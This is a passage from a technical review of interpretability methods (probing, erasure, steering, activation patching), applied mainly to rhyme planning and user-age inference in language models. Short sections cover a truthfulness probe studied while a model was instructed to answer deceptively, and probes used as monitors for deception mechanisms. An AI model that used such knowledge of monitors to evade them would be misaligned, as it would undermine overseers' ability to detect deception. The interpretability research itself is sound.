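Complete erasure is harder in wider models. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models whose hidden states have 768 numbers, and probes fell to chance within 256 deletions in only 4 of 16 runs. On the bracket tasks, even deleting 256 random directions was harmful, and it removed 42% of the gap for one of the models. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so erasing rhyme from it could take hundreds of rounds, and 400 word pairs would be too few to estimate that many directions reliably.

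Deleting a probe's direction can also change hardly anything because the direction points along coordinates that barely vary. This can happen when researchers rescale the coordinates before fitting the probe, since they then have to convert its direction back by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate. Jiang compares the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random ones, and ignores single-direction results if the first is less than three times the second.

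The layer where a property is most decodable may differ from the layer where deleting the probe's direction most reduces the model's accuracy. In the pretrained Pythia-160M model, the probe for bracket depth was best at layer 11, but the largest drop in accuracy came from deleting the direction at layer 7. In the pretrained Mamba model, the best probe was at layer 23 and the largest drop was at layer 19.

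### Taking the direction apart

A direction can also mix parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large set of directions. They ranked the features by how closely each lines up with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

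The instructions told the model to answer deceptively. Deleting 16 features near the top of both lists changed 13% of its answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. The selection method partly explains this gap, since Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was much smaller, as deleting shared features changed 12.2% of answers and deleting the probe's own changed 8.5%. The low overlap between the lists is the sounder result, because it means that the largest components of a probe's weights needn't be the ones that influence the model's answers.

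### Steering and patching

Erasure tests whether the model needs the information to produce its normal output. Steering and patching test whether inserting the information is enough to produce the expected change.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction to a hidden state while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The direction may come from a probe or from the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of texts. With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $h = (2, 1)$ and $\alpha = 3$, the new state is $(3.8, 3.4)$, and the probe's weighted sum rises from 2 to 5. It always rises by exactly $\alpha$, so the probe's own reaction is no evidence of anything. What counts is whether the output changes as the property would predict, for instance whether a model writing verse ends the line with a different rhyme. (Researchers have intervened on phonemes and steered models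 by the user's age.)

In activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Suppose we ask whether "night" and "kite" rhyme in one run and whether "night" and "cake" rhyme in another. If copying the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second changes the answer from "no" to "yes", that vector is enough to determine the answer. A common measure is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

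$$r = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{unpatched}}{\text{source} - \text{unpatched}}$$

The three terms are the model's scores for "yes" in the patched second run, the ordinary second run and the first run. If these are 5.9, 2 and 6, then $r = 3.9/4 = 97.5\%$. This is also Jiang's average for Parity at the second-to-last layer of the pretrained Mamba model. At the last layer, $r$ is 100% by construction, since nothing after it could undo the patch.

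But patching copies everything in the vector, including which words the model has just processed. To test the probe's direction alone, we can copy only the part that lies along it:

$$h_B' = h_B + (w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B)\,w$$

With $h_A = (2, 1)$ and $h_B = (1, -2)$, the weighted sums are 2 and −1, so we add $3w$ to $h_B$ and get $(2.8, 0.4)$. This changes the probe's sum for run B to 2, the same as in run A, and leaves the component of $h_B$ perpendicular to $w$ unchanged.

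Even such a patch can mislead. Jiang describes a finding by Makelov and colleagues that it can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, making it look as if the property had changed. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that other researchers dispute related claims.

### Pushing too hard

Training fits a model's weights to the hidden states that real text produces. A large $\alpha$ can create a hidden state unlike any of these, and the model may then behave unusually. *Why Steering Works* (2026) suggests that small pushes may change behaviour in a targeted way, while large ones risk making the model worse in general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output when an intervention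 activates them. If pushing a model towards "older" makes it write about pensions, the push may have activated a pathway that ordinary signs of age never activate.

A push can also cause problems because it follows a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied hidden states from which a model predicts numbers centred on 300 or on 700. The states for the centres in between lie on a curve. Moving a state in a straight line from 300 towards 700 takes it off the curve, and when the predictions were centred on 500, they were far more spread out than they should have been.

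To check for these problems, researchers can apply a random push of the same size and confirm that the model still gives well-formed answers, as Tiwari and colleagues did. They can also measure how far the new states are from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that its altered states were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, about as much as natural states vary. Interventions at the next token position moved the states about as far but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain these effects.

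*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) steered a model along a direction derived from a probe for its answer, but drew no causal conclusion because the set-up failed a check fixed in advance. A later exploratory experiment swapped part of the hidden state. This often changed which answer the model mentioned next, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. Researchers therefore need to specify which output they expect to change.

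Changing the text avoids unnatural hidden states. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* that researchers who edit a vector often can't be sure they changed only the intended property. Amini's team instead edited Spanish sentences, turning "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) into "la programadora talentosa" and leaving the rest alone. Ordinary probes predicted gender from sentence vectors with over 90% accuracy, but only about 60% when the data included these altered sentences. For rhyme, one could replace the last word of a line with a near-synonym that doesn't rhyme. This would show whether the output depends on the wording, but not which vector carries the information. Speaker age is harder to test this way, because an edit that makes the speaker sound older usually changes the topic or style too.

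### Reading the results

| Decodable? | Does the output change? | What we may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the information we changed, if random changes do much less. It could still be a correlate of the property. |
| Yes | No | There is no sign that the model uses the property at this layer for this output. It may have used it earlier. |
| No | Yes | The model may hold the property in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the change may have disturbed something else. |
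| No | No | There is no evidence of the property here, but a non-linear form remains possible. |

If erasing a property leaves the model's output unchanged, this is evidence that the model doesn't use the property only if a newly trained probe decodes it no better than chance. The same condition applies when the output does change and the claim is that the model needs the property. A change in the output is evidence about the property only if it goes in the expected direction. Even when a linear probe is at chance, the model may still use the information, because its later layers aren't linear. Elazar and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a model can't be using information if a probe for it is at chance.

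### When the probe does better than the answer

Sometimes the model's answers suggest that it isn't using what a probe can decode. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580 is larger. They also trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which number was larger. On 1,600 held-out pairs, the results included:

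| Model | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 55.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% |

The gap is large, but the comparison favours the probe, which had 8,000 labelled training pairs while the model had one worked example in the prompt. The order of the numbers in that example also affected Llama 2's answers. When the example's correct answer came second, Llama 2 always chose the second number, and when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the order, it always chose the first. All the models improved when given up to five examples. After fine-tuning on the training pairs, the seven models answered 91.6% correctly on average, which suggests that much of the gap arose because the models had not learned this particular task.

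The probe and the answer also came from different prompts, because Yuchi and colleagues left the worked example out when they probed. The hidden states they probed were therefore not the ones that produced the answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) avoids this by measuring both on the same run of the model, and defines the gap as

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{probe}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{out}}$$

For Llama 2, subtracting the scores in the table gives 47.6 points, though these come from separate runs.

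One can also find information that a model fails to use by looking only at questions it gets wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer's hidden state recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of such questions, compared with about 2% for guessing. The model may still use that information on the questions it gets right.

Yuchi and colleagues also added the probe's loss to the fine-tuning, which trained the model to make the comparison easy to decode. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. They take this as evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers, though they acknowledge that probing doesn't reveal whether a model uses what it represents. The fine-tuning result doesn't show how the original model used its hidden states either, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

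### When decodability is enough

Some questions, such as whether stored hidden states reveal private information, don't depend on what the model uses. Suppose a company deletes its customers' messages but keeps a hidden state for each one. Anyone who obtains these states, along with the same model and some texts by people of known age, can train a probe and use it to guess the customers' ages, even if age never affected the model's replies.

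A confound such as gardening also matters less here, but grouped folds are still essential because the attacker wants to learn about new people. A linear probe that scores at chance isn't much reassurance, since an attacker can use a more powerful one. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best-performing probe is clearly right for this purpose.

Ravichander and colleagues note that when someone passes a model's vectors to another system, a probe can show what information the vectors hold, however it got there. The probe still does not show whether the new system will use that information.

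Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network are causally linked to a concept, then test these by intervening. But they accept correlation alone for some purposes, such as monitoring. For example, a method that can't distinguish features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it may flag both, and so still help to catch the mechanisms. A probe works as a monitor only if the correlation holds on the texts it is used on, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing probes on data that differs from the training set.

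## What do probes and interventions show about rhyme?

Liao and Shi probed for whether two words rhyme. Other researchers have probed for the sounds of single words, or changed a model's internal vectors while it completed a couplet. These changes give good evidence that many models use information about rhyme when they write verse. Liao and Shi's evidence is weaker than it looks, because their rhyming pairs seem to differ in length from their non-rhyming pairs.

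### Recognising a rhyming pair

Liao and Shi probed eight models in all. They suspected that tokens spanning several letters make it harder for a model to represent sounds, so they also ran six of the models on words with a slash after each letter, as in "k/i/t/e". The other two were versions of ByT5, a Google model that reads text byte by byte and needs no slashes. These are the accuracies at the input layer (0% depth) and at the best of the six depths:

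| Model | Whole words, input | Whole words, best | Split words, input | Split words, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.0% | 71.0% | 68.6% | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 63.4% | 66.2% | 71.7% | 79.1% |
| GPT-neo 2.7B | 68.2% | 72.4% | 73.2% | 83.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5% | 80.8% | 55.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.4% | 80.7% | 56.3% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5% | 79.8% | 56.3% | 85.1% |
| ByT5-base | 45.5% | 81.0% | – | – |
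| ByT5-small | 45.5% | 80.1% | – | – |

Splitting the words raised every model's best score, from 1.9 points for Mistral to 12.9 for GPT-2. Splitting them with commas or dots worked about as well as with slashes. Liao and Shi conclude that ordinary tokens are too coarse for rhyme, but the input-layer scores suggest another explanation for part of the gain.

### What the input layer gives away

Both versions of ByT5 score exactly 45.5% at the input layer. ByT5 puts the same end marker after every text, so the last token's embedding should be identical for all 400 pairs. The probe can then only give every test pair the label that was more common in training. Because the full dataset is balanced, that label is less common in the test set. With random splits into 320 training and 80 test pairs, such a probe should average about 46%.

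BERT also ends every text with a fixed marker, but it adds a vector for the token's position to each embedding. Before the first layer, the marker's vector therefore depends only on how many tokens came before it. A probe on that vector had an accuracy of 56.0% with whole words and 68.6% with split words, whether the words were split with slashes, commas or dots. Splitting the words makes the number of tokens depend on the number of letters, so the probe probably reached 68.6% because the rhyming pairs in this dataset differ from the others in length.

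Liao and Shi's results on counting syllables support this inference, though they don't draw it themselves. For words whose tokens coincide with their syllables, a probe on BERT's input layer predicted the number of syllables with an $R^2$ of 0.999. Those words have as many tokens as syllables, so the marker's position was enough to predict the count.

The same explanation fits the other models. GPT-2 and GPT-neo also add position vectors, so with split words a probe can read both the last letter and the length from the input layer, and it scores 72% to 73%. Llama and Mistral add position information later, inside attention, so a probe can read only the last letter from the input layer, and it scores about 56%. With whole words, the last token may indicate whether the second word is short or common, which could explain how the probe on Llama 3.1 gets 72.5% without any information about the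 first word.

A fairer baseline for these pairs is therefore about 73% rather than 50%. Llama 3.1's best scores of 79.8% and 85.1% are still higher, so its layers probably add some information about how the two words relate. Some of the gain from splitting words may come from length, which a model can track more easily when every letter is a token.

Liao and Shi's random-vector baseline could not have revealed any of this, because random vectors contain no information about length or spelling either. The probe scored between 48.7% and 51.7% on those vectors.

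They don't explain how they chose the non-rhyming pairs, and they required differently spelled endings only for the rhyming ones. If many of the non-rhyming pairs are like "cough, tough", a probe could use the shared spelling, instead of sound, to identify words that don't rhyme. Building both lists from the same words and matching them for shared spelled endings would fix most of these problems.

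Liao and Shi also asked models directly whether two words rhyme. Slashes did not reliably improve the answers, although they had raised the probes' accuracy. Either the models failed to use the extra information, or much of it was not about rhyme. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to write both words in the International Phonetic Alphabet before answering did help. The training set had 200 rhyme examples, 1,000 examples of other sound tasks and 3,000 general conversations. Writing out the pronunciations makes the comparison much easier, so the improvement doesn't show what the original hidden states contained.

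### The sounds of single words

To recognise a rhyme by sound, a model needs information about how each word is pronounced. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, looked for this information in the token embeddings of Llama 3.2 1B, each a list of 2,048 numbers. Their probe has one row of weights for each of 44 English phonemes (distinct speech sounds) and predicts which of them a word contains. It was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for the same kind of probe on random embeddings.

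The 42% for random vectors is surprisingly high, because a random vector contains no information about pronunciation and a probe should almost never get all the phonemes of an unseen word right. McLaughlin and colleagues don't mention holding out any words. If they scored the probe on words it had trained on, 42% is roughly what it can memorise, and the 96% for trained embeddings includes memorisation too. The gap of 54 points still suggests that the trained embeddings contain something systematic. But that could be spelling, since a probe for the sound /k/ could do well by detecting the letters "c" and "k", and Acharya and colleagues found that token embeddings carry a lot of information about letters.

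Liao and Shi had much less success with a similar task. Their probe for pronunciation reached an $R^2$ of only 0.05 at the input layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.39 at the best depth. They numbered the phonemes from 1 to 39 and used linear regression to predict each phoneme's number in order. The numbering is arbitrary, so if phonemes 5 and 35 fit equally well, the probe will predict something like 20, which is an unrelated phoneme. Many of their words also span several tokens, but the probe reads only the last. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence against the result from Llama 3.2.

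### Changing the vowel

McLaughlin and colleagues then used the probe's weights to intervene. They gave the model a prompt that introduces a list of words rhyming with a given word, such as "leet", and changed that word's embedding:

$$E' = E + c(\mu - \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is the probe's row for the word's vowel, $\mu$ is its row for a different vowel, and $c$ sets the size of the change. Suppose each embedding had two numbers, with $E = (3, 1)$, $\xi = (2, 0)$ and $\mu = (0, 1)$. The old vowel's score is $\xi \cdot E = 6$ and the new one's is $\mu \cdot E = 1$. With $c = 1$, the embedding becomes $(1, 2)$ and both vowels score 2. With $c = 2$, it becomes $(-1, 3)$, and the old vowel scores −2 and the new one 3.

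As $c$ increased for "leet", the model's predictions moved from words with an "ee" sound to words with the vowel of "let". This is the kind of change expected from altering the property, and the intervention that produced it used the probe's weights.

When the researchers replaced the vowel of "store" with the vowel of "let", however, small changes produced words with an "ee" sound, which neither word contains. This also happened with other words that have the vowel of "store".

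This is promising evidence that the model uses the directions the probe found, but McLaughlin and colleagues give only examples, with no success rate and no comparison with random directions of the same size. The change might also have moved the embedding of "leet" close to that of "let", so that the model was rhyming with a different word. Checking whether the altered word keeps its meaning in other prompts could rule this out.

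### A head that carries sounds

Even if a word's embedding contains its sounds, the model still has to move that information to the position where it predicts a rhyme. McLaughlin and colleagues looked for the components of Llama 3.2 1B that do this. They used pairs of prompts asking for rhymes with different words, such as "clean" and "track", for which the model's top predictions were "keen" and "back". They then patched the output of one component at a time from one run into the other and measured how far the prediction shifted toward the first run's rhyme, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch.

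Attention head 13 in layer 12 had an average effect of 0.48. The next highest was 0.19, and the mean over all components was 0.002. At the last token of the prompt, this head attends to the word that needs a rhyme.

To see what the head contributes, the researchers treated its output as if it came from the model's last layer and read off the words it favoured. For "clean" these included the Hindi spelling of "een", and for "plush" an Arabic letter for "sh". Shared spelling can't explain this directly, since the scripts have no letters in common. (The model could have learned which letters correspond from names written in both scripts.)

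Two heads in layer 14 have almost the same attention pattern as the head in layer 12. When McLaughlin and colleagues set the output of all three to zero, the model produced a letter and then an ending, such as "l" followed by "ush" for "plush", instead of a rhyme as a single token, and the results did not always rhyme. Leaving any one of the three heads intact restored normal rhyming, so the model doesn't need the layer 12 head to rhyme, even though that head can change the rhyme.

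They also inspected 100 runs by hand. They called the head's output coherent if at least five of the ten words it favoured most sounded like the target, and counted a success if a correct rhyme was among the model's ten likeliest next tokens:

| | Coherent output | Incoherent output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rhyme in the top ten | 55% | 0% |
| No correct rhyme | 25% | 18% |

The published figures add up to 98%. McLaughlin and colleagues describe a coherent output from this head as a prerequisite for success. That is true of these runs, but it doesn't show that an incoherent output causes failure. Rare words could make both the head and the rest of the model fail. The removal experiment also shows that the model can rhyme without this head.

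In a final analysis, the researchers compared the probe's vowel directions with the head's outputs for 5,742 words. When they projected the vowel directions onto the two dimensions in which the outputs vary most, the vowels roughly followed the order of the standard vowel chart, which reflects tongue position. They call this an internal vowel model. The evidence for it is suggestive but not strong, because several vowels are out of place and the head's outputs lined up with the vowel directions only after scaling and shifting.

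### Planning a rhyme in Claude

To complete a couplet, a language model has to write most of the second line before it reaches the rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyming word before it begins that line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

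They did not use linear probes. They used a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the MLP parts of a model with a small number of active features. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write the basic version as

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $h$ is the MLP's input, and $\hat{m}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. Training keeps most of the numbers in $z$ at zero, and each nonzero number is an active feature. Unlike a probe, a transcoder needs no labels. The researchers work out afterwards what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. Anthropic's version had 30 million features, each of which could affect several later layers.

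Lindsey and colleagues found active features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline before a poem's second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end in "green" by injecting a feature for that word. The injection worked only at the newline, several tokens before the rhyme. In a test on 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

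This is strong evidence that Claude sometimes chooses a word in advance and writes towards it. It is weaker evidence that the plan depends on sound, because "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The evidence for that comes from the features active before any intervention, which represented two words that do rhyme with "grab it".

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems and don't report how strong their interventions were. The 70% figure also has a standard error of about nine points, because it comes from 25 poems. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because both Claude and the transcoder are private.

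### Steering the rhyme in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and generated 105 first lines for each. From 85 of these they computed the average hidden state at one position near the end of the line, and took the difference between two families:

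$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{new}} - \bar{h}_{\text{old}})$$

They added $s$ to the hidden state at that one position, then let the model write the second line. For each pair of families, they sampled 1,000 lines, 50 for each of the 20 held-out first lines.

Adding the vector at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most, the steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended in the correct one. The main exceptions were base versions of small models that were bad at rhyming anyway. (Maar and colleagues picked the layer and position with the largest effect for each model, which may make the rates look slightly better than they are.)

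Steering at the last word shows that the models use information about rhyme from that position, but it doesn't show that they plan ahead. Maar and colleagues take the steering results as evidence of planning because, they argue, changing an earlier position could not affect the rhyme unless a plan was there. But replacing "brick" with "rain" in the text would also change the rhyme, whether or not the model plans ahead. Steering at the last word worked best in the lower layers, where the vector may simply make "brick" look like a word that rhymes with "rain".

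Steering at the newline is better evidence of planning because the newline token is the same in every couplet, so any information about rhyme at that position must have come from earlier tokens. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

Maar and colleagues also steered with the weights of a linear probe, which comes closest to testing whether a model uses what a probe decodes. They trained the probe to classify rhyme families from the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, then added the difference between two rows of its weight matrix to the hidden state at the newline. After a first line ending in "brick", the four continuations they print without steering end in "trick", "trick", "stick" and "trick". With steering towards "-ore", they end in "core", "core", "yore" and "lore". The paper reports neither the probe's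 accuracy nor a success rate for this method. When they steered with directions from a sparse autoencoder instead, 832 of 1,000 lines had the new rhyme.

As in Llama 3.2, a few attention heads seem to carry the information. In four couplets, Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B at the newline, saved the outputs of two heads, and patched them into a run without steering. This restored between 59% and 93% of the effect on the next word. Both heads attend to the newline and the last word of the first line. In Gemma 3 27B, blocking attention to both positions broke the rhymes, while blocking either one alone did little harm. Here too, removing only one copy of the information would have wrongly suggested that rhyming doesn't depend on it.

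These models seem to carry forward a rhyme sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the last word toward "light" or "night", the probability of either word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may need a larger model, such as Claude.

### Do the other words in the line prepare for the rhyme?

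A model could represent the rhyme throughout a line without that representation affecting the words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen therefore distinguish forward planning, where an internal representation causes a later word, from backward planning, where the representation also affects the words leading up to that later word. They studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 985 couplets.

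Their transcoders contained features for parts of a rhyme, such as a vowel or a final consonant. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the activations of these features by −3 and added the features of another couplet's rhyme at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is substantial, since even the 14B model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering.

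A test for backward planning used lines that the model had written with and without steering towards a new rhyme. The last word of each line was removed, and the model filled it in while being steered towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines, so the words written under steering had not made that rhyme more likely.

The traced circuits suggest why the model rarely prepares a rhyme in advance. Near the end of the second line, the model activates features for "near the end of a line of poetry". These make it attend back to the end of the first line and fetch the rhyme from there, so it has little use for the rhyme before then. Some circuits in the 14B model did contain features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

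Maar and colleagues reached a different conclusion using another test. They deleted the first line as well as the last word, then had the model complete what remained. For instance, the model might again complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick". All 23 models produced words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering toward a new family, they produced words from that family at similar rates.

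The two results are compatible. With the first line deleted, the model has only the second line to go on, so even slight preparation for the rhyme can show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, where the model could still find a rhyme, so slight preparation would make little difference. Meaning may also explain part of the result of Maar and colleagues. A first line ending in "night" often leads to a second line about darkness, which is likely to end in "night" or "light" even if the model isn't preparing a rhyme. The steered lines are harder to explain this way, because their first lines came from the old rhyme family, but the steering vector could carry some meaning along with the sound.

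### Smaller models don't seem to use the newline

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders in seven combinations. He suppressed features for the expected rhyme and injected one for another word, at every position in turn. In all seven combinations, as in Claude, only one position had any effect. That position was the final token of the prompt (or in one case the token before it), right next to the rhyme, whereas in Claude it was the newline.

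An effect just before the model chooses a word is weak evidence of planning, because a feature that promotes a word does so most directly at that position. Random features also had their largest effects there, though these were far smaller. Only two combinations changed the output much, giving the injected word a probability of 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B.

When Jacopin injected a word at the newline and let the model write the whole line, the model usually wrote that word immediately. In one set of 720 lines, it was the first word in 703, and the rhyme at the end did not change. He chose features by the words they promote, so these tests could have missed a plan stored in other features.

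His last experiment avoids that problem by replacing the entire hidden state at the newline, at every layer, with the one from a poem whose previous line ended in a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. If these models had stored the rhyme mainly at the newline, the replacement should have changed far more lines.

This fits the results of Maar and colleagues, who could change the rhyme in small models by intervening at the last word of the first line, but had little effect at the newline. Small models can use the rhyme without first copying it to the newline. The weak effect there is evidence that they keep little information about rhyme at the newline, but not that they lack this information.

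Models also use rhyme information only in contexts where rhyme is expected. Jacopin's base models never rhymed when given a bare prompt, but rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt was designed to elicit verse. Intervening on rhyme information in an ordinary sentence could therefore easily have no effect on a model's output, even if the model would use that information in a poem.

### Sound or spelling?

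Most of these experiments don't show whether the models use sound or spelling. All the steered rhymes that Maar and colleagues print end in the same letters as the target, such as "core" and "lore" or "light" and "bright". A direction that represented the final letters, rather than the sound, could have produced the same lines.

Some evidence suggests that sound matters. Hanna and Ameisen report that the features for a rhyme often respond to several spellings of the same sound, and the head in Llama 3.2 promotes tokens from other scripts. These observations show what features and heads respond to or promote, but they don't directly test which information determines the rhyme.

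A better test of whether a model uses sound or spelling would be to steer it towards the rhyme in "night" and count last words like "white", which rhymes but is spelled differently, and "weight", which ends in the same letters but doesn't rhyme. If the model is using sound, steering should make "white" more common but not "weight".

### Which claims have causal support?

| Claim | Support from interventions | Models |
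|---|---|---|
| A probe's vowel directions affect which rhymes the model suggests | A few examples | Llama 3.2 1B |
| The model uses information about rhyme from the end of the first line | Strong | The 23 models of Maar and colleagues, less so in the weakest rhymers |
| The model stores the rhyme, or a rhyming word, at the newline | Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B |
| The model shapes the whole line to fit the rhyme | Good examples in Claude, mixed elsewhere | Claude 3.5 Haiku, perhaps larger open models |
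| The model uses what a pair probe reads to judge whether two words rhyme | None | The models of Liao and Shi |

Producing a rhyme and recognising one are different tasks, so the steering results can't supply the evidence missing from the last row. One could test that row's claim by training a probe on word pairs matched for length and spelling, then checking whether steering along the probe's direction changes the model's answers about whether pairs such as "night" and "cake" rhyme.

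## What do probes and interventions show about speaker age?

Linear probes recover age labels almost perfectly from conversations that a language model wrote to fit those labels. Word counts recover them just as well, so the probes' accuracy is weak evidence that the probed model infers anything about age. Steering gives fairly good evidence that a chatbot can adapt its advice to an age it attributes to the user, but it is unclear how often that age is right. Only one of the studies below compares a linear probe's age readings with the ages of real people, and it had 19 volunteers, all adults and 17 under 35.

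### Reviews by people who gave their age

*SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), an early study, did use real people, though its probe was not linear. It used 5,269 English reviews from the website Trustpilot by reviewers who had stated their age. Reviewers under 35 were labelled "young" and those over 45 "old". The study left out everyone in between to avoid errors near the boundary, which also makes the task easier because the two groups are at least ten years apart.

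The models were versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, both variants of BERT. Lauscher and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each review and trained a small two-layer neural network on these averages. They measured the network's F1 score and the length of Voita and Titov's online code, and the two measures mostly agreed.

They conclude that the models encode age and gender. They show the age scores only as points on graphs, so the trends are easier to report than the level:

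- Higher layers tended to give better scores for age, but the differences between layers were small compared with the variation across five runs.
- Scores improved with more pre-training. Averaged over all their datasets, most of which concerned gender, F1 rose by 0.3 points between 100 million and 1 billion words and by 8.6 points between 1 billion and 30 billion.
- DeBERTa beats RoBERTa on general language tests, but its vectors were no better for predicting age or gender.
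- Training RoBERTa further on other tasks, such as sentiment analysis, lowered the age scores from about layer 10 onwards.

The effect of pre-training is the most informative of these results. The reviews and labels stayed the same while the model changed, so topic differences between younger and older reviewers can't explain the improvement alone. Topic differences could still explain much of the score, because younger and older customers may buy different things, and Lauscher and colleagues don't report how well a classifier could predict age from the words alone.

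### Conversations written to order

The best-known linear probes for age come from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They built TalkTuner, a prototype chatbot that runs on Meta's Llama 2 Chat 13B and has a panel showing how the model seems to represent the user.

Chen and colleagues could not find chatbot conversations labelled with the user's age, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write 4,000 of them. In each prompt, the researchers named one of four age bands: child (under 13), adolescent (13 to 17), adult (18 to 64) or older adult (over 64). They requested a conversation in which the topic or the user's way of talking reflected that age.

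To train the probes, the researchers ended each conversation with the start of a chatbot reply, "I think the age of this user is". At every layer, they saved the hidden state at the last token, a list of 5,120 numbers, and fitted one logistic regression per age band. At the best layer, the probes classified 98% of 800 held-out conversations correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. About 300 to 500 training conversations per band were enough to get close to this accuracy.

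Accuracy generally rose with depth. The added sentence is the same in every conversation, so its last token always has the same embedding, and a probe on that embedding would be at chance. Accuracy can only rise as attention brings in information from the conversation, even if that is only the word "retirement". The rise therefore doesn't show that the probe is picking up more than information from the raw text, though Chen and colleagues take it as a sign of this.

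GPT-4, when asked to guess the age band of each invented user, agreed with the intended label in 88% of conversations. Most disagreements were between neighbouring bands. Children and adolescents were confused in 6.9% of conversations, and adults and older adults in 3.9%. The probe matched the labels more often than GPT-4 did, probably because it could learn from 3,200 labelled examples how the generating models distinguished children from adolescents, while GPT-4 had to apply its own distinction.

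### Word counts do just as well

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reanalysed the TalkTuner data and found that counts of words and short character strings also predict age with a score of 0.98, without a language model.

Garg proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score that some declared set of simple inputs can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

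$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg defines this for $R^2$, but the same reasoning applies to accuracy. For age in TalkTuner, the floor is 0.98 and the ceiling can't be above 1, so the headroom is at most two percentage points. The probe also scores 0.98, so $U$ is about zero. A model that represents the user's age in detail could get almost the same score on these conversations as one that doesn't represent it at all.

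The instructions to the generating models help explain why counting words works so well. All of them allowed the conversation to state the user's age and encouraged topics that reflect it. Half added that any stated age should be a number. A classifier can therefore do well by looking for "I'm 72", "homework" and "grandchildren". Splitting the data by speaker wouldn't prevent this, because each conversation has its own invented user.

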